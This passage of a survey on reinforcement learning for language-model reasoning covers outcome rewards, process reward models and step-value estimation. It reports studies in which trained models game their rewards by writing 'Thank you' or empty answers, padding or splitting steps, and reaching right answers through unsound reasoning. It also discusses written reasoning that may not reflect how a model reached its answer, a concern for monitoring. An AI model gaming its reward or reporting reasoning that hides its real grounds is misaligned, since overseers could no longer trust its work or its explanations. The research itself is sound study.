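They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and first rewarded only the final number (the number of activities or the length of the subsequence). On scheduling, with a majority vote over 256 attempts, the model's accuracy on the number rose from about 24% to 68%, and it also named the right set of activities for 34% of the test problems, up from 0.4%. An outcome reward can therefore improve parts of a response that it doesn't cover.

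However, the chosen activities are part of the model's final output, and the written steps improved far less. Many responses began with a list of activities meant to be in order of finish time. That list was exactly right 0.17% of the time before RL and 0.43% after. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact set of activities instead of their number, the majority vote was right on 72% of problems, but the sorting was still right only about 2% of the time. The model was evidently not finding its schedules by sorting the activities correctly and working down the list. In a chess experiment described later, outcome-only RL made a model's stated evaluations of positions worse.

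On the subsequence task, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only short final answers. Its majority-vote accuracy on the subsequence's length still rose above the base model's, but it rarely identified the right subsequence. A small bonus for including a reasoning section kept the responses long but didn't fix the problem of wrong subsequences. Rewarding the exact subsequence raised majority-vote accuracy on the subsequence from about 8% to 42%.

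Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model had learned superficial heuristics for the length. They trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict the model's answers from features of each list, such as its size and how often its numbers rise. The forest explained 74% of the variation in the answers after RL and none before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct lengths also depend on these features, so the answers of a model that solved the problems correctly would be predictable too. The model rarely gave a correct subsequence, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

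When the model was rewarded only for an intermediate step, sorting the activities correctly, it began to give the whole sorted list as its final schedule, and its accuracy fell to nearly 0. Adding the rewards for the number and the exact set restored the accuracy but didn't improve the sorting.

Bangera and Gupta, whose 1-billion-parameter model didn't get better at representing arithmetic mistakes during RL, also looked for where in a response its activations changed. At the final answer token, a classifier could distinguish early from late checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the reasoning steps, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance. This fits the idea that RL can change how a model answers more than how it reasons, but accuracy rose by only 3.3 points in that run, so there may have been little change to find.

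### Right answers from wrong steps

Outcome-based RL reinforces wrong steps when they lead to right answers. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that this seems to happen on many of the problems models fail to learn. They studied hard problems, which a model solved less than 10% of the time before RL, and called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

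| Model | No correct rollout (%) | Learned (%) | Unlearnable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5 | 25.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 31.6 | 21.9 |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because the team counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if three training runs agreed. Among the problems that had correct rollouts and on which the runs agreed, roughly half were unlearnable.

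The gap remained when the team used extra sampling and stored rollouts to give every problem one correct rollout in each group of eight, so a shortage of correct rollouts on these problems doesn't seem to explain it. Using groups of 64 rollouts, weakening the clipping, or removing the KL penalty didn't close the gap either.

The team then asked GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in rollouts with correct answers. It gave much lower grades on the unlearnable problems than on the learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. One of the unlearnable problems asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so the volume is 32. The model instead described a flat square with two corners at negative coordinates, which the problem rules out. It gave the square's area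 as 256 instead of 128, then multiplied by an unjustified 1/8 to get 32.

Unsound reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck can earn most of the rewards on a hard problem, even if sound reasoning is far more reliable. Suppose one rollout in a thousand is sound, sound rollouts succeed 90% of the time, and unsound ones succeed 2% of the time. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 90 are sound and correct, and 1,998 are unsound and correct, so more than 95% of the rewarded rollouts contain unsound reasoning. A sound rollout still has a higher average advantage, as the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* requires, but the model rarely samples one. The problem comes from both noisy credit assignment and a reward that doesn't depend on how the model got its answer.

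Chen, He and Zhao attribute the unlearnable problems to flawed internal representations. They compared the gradients from correct rollouts on different problems and found that those from unlearnable problems had little in common with the rest, so progress on other problems didn't carry over to them. Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since the reasoning behind each one may be wrong in a different way. But SFT on correct solutions from another model didn't close the gap, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. Training on similar problems or on simpler parts of the original ones didn't help much either, even though the model learned the simpler parts well. With longer training, rewards on some of the unlearnable problems rose sharply, but performance on other problems fell, so the model may have memorized the answers.

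### Counting only solutions with approved reasoning

The best evidence that RL improves reasoning comes from the same paper as the theorem, by Wen, Liu and colleagues. They argue that pass@k overstates base models' ability, because with enough attempts a base model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. In the earlier example of 10 attempts with 2 correct answers, pass@5 was 78%. If the judge approves only one of the two solutions, CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

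Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome-only RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew and sometimes overtook the RL model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@k, the RL model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more persuasive because those problems came out after the base model's training data was collected. RL made less difference on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

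They also repeated the RL training and graded solutions along the way. The share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from the first steps onward. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the solutions. RL can no longer remove these flaws once every rollout in a group has the right answer.

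All of this depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1. It graded each solution three times, and the team reported results for solutions approved at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They also checked its judgments by hand on some of the hardest problems. Repeated grading helps if the judge's mistakes are random, because a judge that misses an error half the time will miss it three times in a row only 12.5% of the time. It doesn't help with kinds of error the judge can't detect, since the judge will approve those every time.

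Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge by planting errors in 720 correct solutions by two newer Qwen models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. In one test, they changed a single number in the middle of each solution and left the final answer alone. The original judge approved 90% of the untouched solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. Two larger judges approved 93% and 98% of the damaged solutions, as many as they approved when the solutions were untouched. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference.

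The two larger judges were much stricter when only the final answer was wrong, but became more lenient again when the team also replaced the right answer with the same wrong one throughout the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge approved most of the wrong answers too.

This weakens the evidence from CoT-Pass@k without refuting it. A single altered number in an otherwise correct solution is a subtle error, and the following steps still use the right value. A base model's errors may be far cruder and easier to spot. The judges do reject some of the reasoning of older models, since the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models. It isn't clear how much of the rejected reasoning is wrong and how much only looks incoherent, which RL might fix without making the reasoning more correct. Taşaltı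 and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after RL, so their audit tests the measure but doesn't try to replicate the main finding.

For newer models, the gap averaged only 4.1 points. That could mean that they reason better, but the gap would also be small if the judges approved nearly every solution with a right answer.

A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems and rated the logic of its solutions to 45 of them. The share of valid solutions was 56% for the base model and 40% after outcome-only RL, a difference of about seven problems. They measured the base model's accuracy with a prompt that asked for direct answers without reasoning, so it is hard to know what the 56% describes. Their CoT-Pass@1 score counts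 only final answers, so it isn't comparable to Wen and colleagues' measure.

### What readers of the reasoning need

People need different things from a model's reasoning depending on why they read it. A mathematician checking a proof needs correct steps and enough detail to verify them. It doesn't matter if the model knew the result before it wrote the proof, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. A student needs much the same, and could learn a bad method from a solution like the one with the flat square.

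Someone monitoring a model for misconduct, or asking why it turned down a loan application, needs the model's answer to depend on its written reasoning. If the model reached its answer before writing the reasoning, the reasoning may be a plausible justification that omits the real grounds. A high CIR would help but wouldn't be enough, because the answer can also depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

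The results on hard mathematics are somewhat reassuring for monitoring, because if a model can't do a task without writing out its work, at least part of the computation has to happen in the writing. The Stanford team's comparison of training with and without reasoning is a practical way to identify such tasks. When a model can do a task without writing out its work, its written reasoning is much weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.

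### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and some of the problems probably shrink with size. In the Stanford study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. SR generally improved during RL for the 7-billion-parameter model, but its CIR still ended near 0 on some tasks. A larger model can also do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so its answers may depend less on its written reasoning for easy tasks, even if they depend on it heavily for hard ones.

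Companies' models differ from the ones in these studies in training as well as size. Alam and Rastogi's runs and the Stanford runs without SFT started from models with no training in long reasoning, while companies usually fine-tune on thousands or millions of worked solutions before RL. Since 64 examples repaired much of the damage in the Stanford study, the written reasoning probably collapses completely less often in companies' models. Even without SFT, the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer responses as RL on mathematics and code progressed. But its answers didn't necessarily depend on the longer reasoning, and it mixed languages, which made the reasoning harder to check.

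Wrong steps behind right answers have less to do with model size, because an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, whatever the model's size. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Wen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model was the largest that any of these teams trained, and the judge still found flawed solutions to problems that the model answered correctly almost every time.

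## Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can mark a step as wrong even when the final answer is right. It takes the problem and the solution so far, and outputs a score for the latest step, often between 0 and 1. In the failed attempt at the counting problem, a good PRM would give high scores to the counts of 50 and 20 and to the overlap of 10, and a low score to the line that subtracts the 10 instead of adding it.

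Developers typically build a PRM by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a small layer that produces a score. The model processes the solution once and gives a score at the end of each step, based only on the text up to that point. A generative PRM instead writes a critique in ordinary language before labeling the steps.

Developers can use a PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions or to provide the reward in RL. The second use requires a much more reliable PRM. If a PRM overrates a certain kind of step, the error does little harm while the policy rarely writes such steps, but RL will train the policy to write more of them.

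### Labels from people

The earliest PRMs learned from human judgments of individual steps, and results from the two best-known studies seemed to conflict on whether these judgments were worth the cost. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). On grade-school problems, both produced about the same final-answer accuracy. However, achieving a low rate of reasoning errors among correct answers required either step labels or a learned reward model that approximated them.

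In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. They collected about 800,000 human labels, later published as PRM800K, and used a PRM to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem from the MATH benchmark. The PRM's choices were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting.

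The OpenAI team had a stronger base model, harder problems and far more labels, which may be enough to explain the difference. But they used the PRM only to choose among solutions, not to train the policy, so their result is little evidence of how well PRMs work as rewards in RL.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues replaced them with sampling in *Math-Shepherd* (2024). From the end of each step, a model writes several continuations, and the step counts as good if at least one of them reaches the correct answer. (Later sections cover the use of such sampling to compute credit during RL itself.)

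This kind of label shows whether the model can still reach the correct answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is correct. Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each step. On a hard problem, even a correct step might lead to the right answer only 5% of the time. All eight continuations would then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the correct step would usually get a bad label. And if the model notices and repairs a mistake in 20% of continuations, the mistake will get a good label 83% of the time.

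More sampling would make the estimates more precise without changing what they measure. Even a perfect estimate would be higher after the second miscount in the solution with 45 and 15, because that miscount makes the right answer more likely.

### Labels learned from final answers

Two methods from 2026 do without both human labels and sampled continuations. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step. They assume that a solution with a right answer contains no wrong step and that a solution with a wrong answer contains at least one. Their PRM, LCA, estimates the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by the end of step t. It then combines these estimates into one for the whole solution:

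p(solution) = Σₜ wₜ × pₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α)

The weights favor the steps with the highest error probabilities, and do so more strongly when α is smaller. If the three steps of the failed attempt have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their plain average is 0.37, but with α = 0.2 the formula gives 0.87. Training pushes the weighted average toward 1 for solutions with wrong answers and toward 0 for the rest. Correct steps appear in both groups, so training on solutions with right answers keeps the error probabilities of these steps low. Under the assumption, wrong steps appear only in solutions that fail.

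The team spread some weight over all the steps because using the highest pₜ alone had made the PRM give meaningful estimates only at the last step, where the whole solution was available. At every other step, it had given the same trivial value. Spreading the weight prevented this.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a generative PRM with GRPO. Given a problem and a finished solution, the model reasons in writing, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the step labels. Their method, TIPS, relies on the idea that checking the steps is a good way to find out whether the answer is right, so RL should reinforce careful checking.

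They support this with a lower bound on how much information the written thinking contains about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

D is whether the answer is right, R is what the model has computed before it starts its written thinking, and Y is the true labels of the steps. H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that before the thinking, the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit), that the prediction of D is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and that the true step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about D. The thinking must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels. The bound is useless if the model can guess D without thinking, or if the step labels do little to predict D.

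The usual test for PRMs is ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which the PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and on error-free ones. The table gives results for the easiest and hardest of its four parts and the average over all four.

| Source of the labels | Model | Grade school (GSM8K) | Olympiad level (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 |
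|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Final answers (LCA) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| No training as a PRM | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Final answers (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

Math-Shepherd's labels are almost as useful as human ones on easy problems and nearly useless on the hardest. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, though the two training sets also contain different problems and solutions. LCA learned from Math-Shepherd's solutions without their step labels. The same base model trained with the original labels averaged only 27.8, which was lower than LCA, so discarding the step labels helped in this case.

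TIPS used 3,200 solutions, and its average came close to the 87.9 of OpenAI's o1-mini. Most of the improvement depends on the written thinking. For the closely related Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS added 13.9 points when the model wrote out its thinking first, but only 0.7 when it gave just labels. The improvement also depends on the base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting the outcome, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned a shortcut for telling good solutions from bad ones.

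Training on final answers can miss errors in solutions that still reach the right answer, such as the one with 45 and 15. LCA's training treats all of that solution's steps as correct because it ends in 40. In TIPS, a model that catches the miscounts and therefore predicts that the answer is wrong gets a reward of 0. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers with flawed reasoning violate their assumption. If such solutions are rare in the data, a PRM may still learn from the others what a miscount looks like. Such solutions are probably more common on hard problems, where a model's correct answers come mostly from luck.

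### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

In standard RL, the return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Summing PRM scores this way rewards padding. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 2.9. Repairing the third step so that it scores 0.9 raises the total by 0.7, but leaving the mistake and adding a harmless remark that scores 0.9 raises it by 0.9. The lowest score stays at 0.2 until the model repairs the third step, however many remarks it adds.

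In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the two. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst step's score, and later steps a return of 0. In practice, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T), with T = 0.1, and leave the rest of the RL code unchanged. For the four scores above, the third step gets 99.7% of the weight, and the total is 0.202.

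The PRM was trained on PRM800K and then used for RL on about 8,000 MATH problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version that summed the PRM's step scores collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, it averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the base model. The version that used the minimum step score reached 49.3% without checking final answers, while ordinary outcome rewards reached 48.3%. The minimum-score version needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of outcome rewards on MATH-500.

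The collapse came from how the PRM scored different kinds of steps, not from padding. The PRM gave high scores to planning steps and low scores to steps in which the model calculated and made mistakes. Adding up these scores made planning more likely and calculating less likely, until the model planned and never solved anything. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does report padding in a separate comparison, where the policy's reward under an ordinary PRM rose quickly while its solutions grew long and repetitive and its accuracy fell.

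Even with the minimum, PURE failed. After about 270 updates, the PRM-based reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. A PRM of this type scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow, so a response like "Thank you" can score well because it contains no mathematical error.

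Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and gave the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of the five-point lead over outcome rewards alone came from AMC23, a 40-problem set where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were spread more evenly and the average rose from 43.8% to 47.6%, so the combination does seem to help. But when the PRM rewards were doubled, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the PRM detected the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

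Using the minimum also loses some of the separate credit that step scores were supposed to give each step. In the failed attempt, the correct counts and the discovery of the overlap get the same return as the wrong subtraction that follows them. Cheng and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the earlier steps led to the worst one, but GRPO's equal credit also fails to distinguish correct steps from a later mistake.

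Summing step rewards can also be safe if none of them can be positive. CRM, the reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome*, estimates the probability h that a step goes wrong given that the earlier ones were right. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is never above 0, so an extra step can't raise the total. If the four scores above were values of 1 − h, the total would be −1.93, and a harmless remark with a score of 0.99 would lower it to −1.94. The total is the logarithm of the probability that no step has gone wrong, and training ties that probability to the correctness of the final answer.

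In RL without answer checks, CRM averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, against 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for an ordinary PRM. It even beat outcome rewards, which averaged 43.7%, though much of that lead came from two AIME sets of 30 problems each. Zhang and colleagues saw no reward hacking with CRM during their run, so summing scores seems to cause trouble only when the scores are positive.

### Using the PRM only to find the first error

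Other designs keep the answer check and rely less on the PRM. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that standard tests measure whether a PRM can locate the first error, while RL methods use its raw scores, whose meaning is unclear. The paper's method, VPPO, uses the PRM only to locate the first error. When a rollout's answer is wrong, VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error and the steps before it as the good prefix.

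Tokens in a correct rollout get a credit of 1, tokens in the good prefix of a wrong rollout get 0.5, and all other tokens get 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average. Suppose two of eight rollouts of the counting problem are correct, and the other six each have three steps of equal length, with only the last step wrong. The average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 × 2/3) / 8 = 0.5.

| Tokens | GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO |
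|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Sound steps in wrong rollouts | −0.25 | 0 |
| The wrong step | −0.25 | −0.5 |

If all eight rollouts fail in this way, GRPO learns nothing, while VPPO gives the sound steps +0.17 and the wrong one −0.33.

In 3,000 wrong rollouts, the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average, and 88% of the rollouts had at least one sound step. To test whether these prefixes were useful, the team took AIME 2025 problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts and sampled 32 new continuations from each prefix. On eight of the problems, at least one prefix led to a correct answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each amount to 1,024 further attempts per problem, and some would probably have succeeded without a prefix.

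VPPO is also the clearest case of a policy exploiting the definition of a step. The team prompted the model to number its steps, then used software to divide the text at those numbers. When every token before the first error earned credit, the model learned to break large steps into many tiny ones, so that more of its text came before the error. The team fixed this by withholding credit from a stretch of text just before the error, equal in length to the problem statement. They admit that this works in practice but has no deeper justification.

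### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) leaves GRPO unchanged when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong, which happened on 46% of MATH problems for its smaller model before training.

In those groups, each step's score is added to all later scores in its rollout. The step's credit is this sum minus the group's average sum, divided by the standard deviation. The team proves that a trick brings no advantage if it raises all these sums by the same amount or scales them by the same factor. A trick that only some rollouts use, such as padding, can still bring an advantage. The formula also has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If all the scores are positive, the sums shrink from the first step to the last, so final steps tend to get negative credit however good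 they are.

Much of the benefit comes from the gate. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using only the product of the PRM's scores as the reward gave an average of 10.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. Limiting that reward to the all-wrong groups raised the average to 26.7%, and VeriGate's step-by-step credit raised it to 27.8%. Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, reached 26.6%. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% for its two models are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6, and most of the 3.0-point gain comes from AMC problems.

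Agrawal and colleagues also scored the trained models' solutions with a second PRM not used in training. The model trained on the product of scores got 0.51 from its own PRM but only 0.03 from the second, while VeriGate's model got 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved under 2% of these hard problems, so the model trained on the product had mostly learned to write solutions that its own PRM scores highly.

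### Having a language model mark the wrong steps

In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) prompt a general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters to list the wrong steps in each rollout, instead of training a PRM. The model does this four times, and a vote decides which steps count as wrong. Every token gets a reward of 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, minus 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step.

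Unlike VPPO and VeriGate, CAPO can penalize wrong steps in rollouts with right answers, but whether training discourages those steps depends on the rest of the group. Suppose one of eight rollouts is the sound solution, one is the solution with 45 and 15, in which all three steps are miscounts, and six are failures with one wrong step out of three. If all steps are the same length, the average reward is 0.125. The miscounts get 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, so training still makes them more likely, though less so than the sound steps, which get +1.875. If the other seven rollouts are all sound, the average is 1.875 and the miscounts get −0.875. GRPO would provide no training signal from this second group because every answer is right. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' observation that feedback on steps matters most late in training.

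A larger penalty would discourage the miscounts sooner, but average accuracy fell from 29.4% to 27.4% when the team raised the penalty from 1 to 5. With too high a penalty, the model learned to write long series of simple, correct steps that didn't lead to the answer.

All three methods improve modestly on GRPO. Each paper used its own benchmarks, so the averages are comparable only within a row.

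| Method | Model | GRPO (%) | With step feedback (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 | 1.7 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 | 1.4 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 44.8 | 1.9 |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8 | 27.8 | 3.0 |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 43.6 | 1.6 |
| CAPO | Llama-3-1B | 15.9 | 18.8 | 2.9 |
| CAPO | Llama-3-3B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 1.8 |
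| CAPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3 | 32.3 | 1.0 |
| CAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 37.0 | 2.5 |

CAPO's figures use whichever voting method worked best with each model, so they are slightly inflated. Its GRPO baseline for Qwen2.5-7B also scored slightly below the SFT model it started from (34.7%), so that run may have been weak. And CAPO's judge is at least ten times the size of the policy, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's knowledge. VPPO's results are more convincing because they are consistent across three models. VPPO also raised pass@128 on AIME problems by 2.5 to 6.6 points over GRPO, so the higher pass@1 didn't come with a narrower range of problems solved. In the same experiments, two simpler methods that combined step judgments into a single reward for the whole rollout mostly did worse than GRPO.

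### DeepSeek's three objections

DeepSeek gave three reasons for deciding against PRMs for R1. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions, but not useful enough in RL to justify the additional computation. It published no figures for these experiments.

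The objection about defining steps has held up well. Later methods divide solutions at blank lines or at numbers the model writes itself, and VPPO's policy learned to exploit the numbers. One version of PURE put its whole solution into a single step. The problem gets worse outside mathematics. When Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on agents that use tools, its average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, to at most 49.1%. They explain that agents often fail by omitting a necessary action, which leaves no wrong step to find.

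Judging steps in mathematics has become much easier since 2025. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 final-answer labels now does far better on ProcessBench than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K. But a judge that scores well on that benchmark may still miss subtle errors. In the audit of CoT-Pass@k, judges approved more than 90% of solutions with a single altered number. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness in PRMs, which tend to give too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps, and tries to reduce it by training on pairs of correct and incorrect steps. A better judge may also help less than expected. When TIPS chose among eight solutions to each problem, 73.3% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.8% for the same model without the training.

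Later work mostly supports DeepSeek on reward hacking. PURE was hacked in every run that relied on the PRM alone. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies trained on PRM scores ended up writing empty, nonsensical or single-step answers, even when the PRM had learned without labels. Policies in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reached nearly perfect PRM scores while their accuracy stayed flat, and 43% of the increase in reward came from style.

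"Inevitably" may still be too strong. CRM completed its run without answer checks, and PURE needed them on only a tenth of its problems. But these runs were short. PURE's lasted at most 1,000 updates, whereas DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter RL model for more than 10,000, which would give a policy far more time to exploit a PRM's weaknesses. The extra compute depends on the design. With VPPO's small PRM, each update took only about 1.1 times as long as in GRPO, while CAPO needs a model with at least 70 billion parameters to critique every rollout four times.

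## Estimating the value of a step from final outcomes

A step's true advantage is the change it makes in the chance of a correct final answer. Developers can estimate that chance without a learned judge of steps by stopping a solution after the step, having the policy finish it K times, and taking the fraction of completions that are correct as the value. In the counting problem, if 12 of 16 completions reach the correct answer of 40 after the step that identifies the overlap, the estimated value at that point is 0.75.

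Few RL environments allow this, because most can restart only from the beginning. But a language model can restart from any point in a solution if prompted with the text up to that point.

### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this kind of sampling to replace the value model, or critic, in PPO:

1. The policy samples eight rollouts of each problem, and software cuts them into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
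2. From each boundary between steps, the policy writes K = 9 continuations, and a program checks their final answers.
3. Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it.
4. PPO updates the policy on the original rollouts. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

The team started from fine-tuned versions of DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. With both models, VinePPO scored higher than PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K. Each VinePPO update of the 7B model on MATH took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time. For the 1.1B model, the team reports nine times fewer updates and three times less time, though its average update times imply a time saving closer to twofold.

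To find out why PPO did worse, the team estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations. PPO's critic did well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in values. But for most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. It may have learned to tell promising problems from hopeless ones without learning to compare steps within a problem. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution, where the text is less like its training data, while the sampled estimates became more accurate.

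VinePPO's estimates, each based on nine continuations, were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. This accuracy was possible only because most values were close to 0 or 1. When the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05.

### What the estimates cost

If the true value is V, an estimate from K continuations has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K). This is largest at V = 0.5, where 16 continuations give √(0.25/16) = 0.125. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.18. The table assumes a solution with 50 steps and values near 0.5.

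| Continuations per step (K) | Standard error of a value | Standard error of a step's credit | Continuations for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 450 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 800 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 6,400 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

If a single rollout has 10,000 tokens, the continuations average about 5,000, so assigning credit within that rollout with K = 16 takes around 4 million tokens.

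Even 200 continuations may be too few to measure the effect of a typical step. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured 30,000 steps by Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using 128 continuations for each estimate. On average, a step raised the value by 0.032 in successful solutions and lowered it by 0.021 in failed ones. These averages mix helpful and harmful steps, so some individual steps change the value far more. About 30% of the steps in failed solutions raised the estimated value, and about 33% of those in successful solutions lowered it. GRPO gives these steps credit with the opposite sign to their estimated effect, though noise in the estimates probably explains some of the mismatches.

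Noise also makes individual credits hard to interpret. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, two routine lines of algebra get credits of −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. With nine continuations, changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

Training can tolerate much of this error, because the estimates are right on average for any K and the errors cancel over many rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO still worked with K = 1, and that accuracy improved with K = 3 and again with K = 9. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how often estimates from a few continuations matched estimates from 32 on the sign of a change in value. The signs matched 74% of the time with two continuations and 92% with eight. However, the small samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations, which inflates the agreement, and the models were diffusion language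 models, which don't write strictly from left to right.

GRPO's errors also cancel over many rollouts, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves for large groups. The benefit of sampling is therefore less noise, which more ordinary rollouts would also provide. The 4 million tokens in the example would be enough to generate 400 of them.

### Longer segments and shared beginnings

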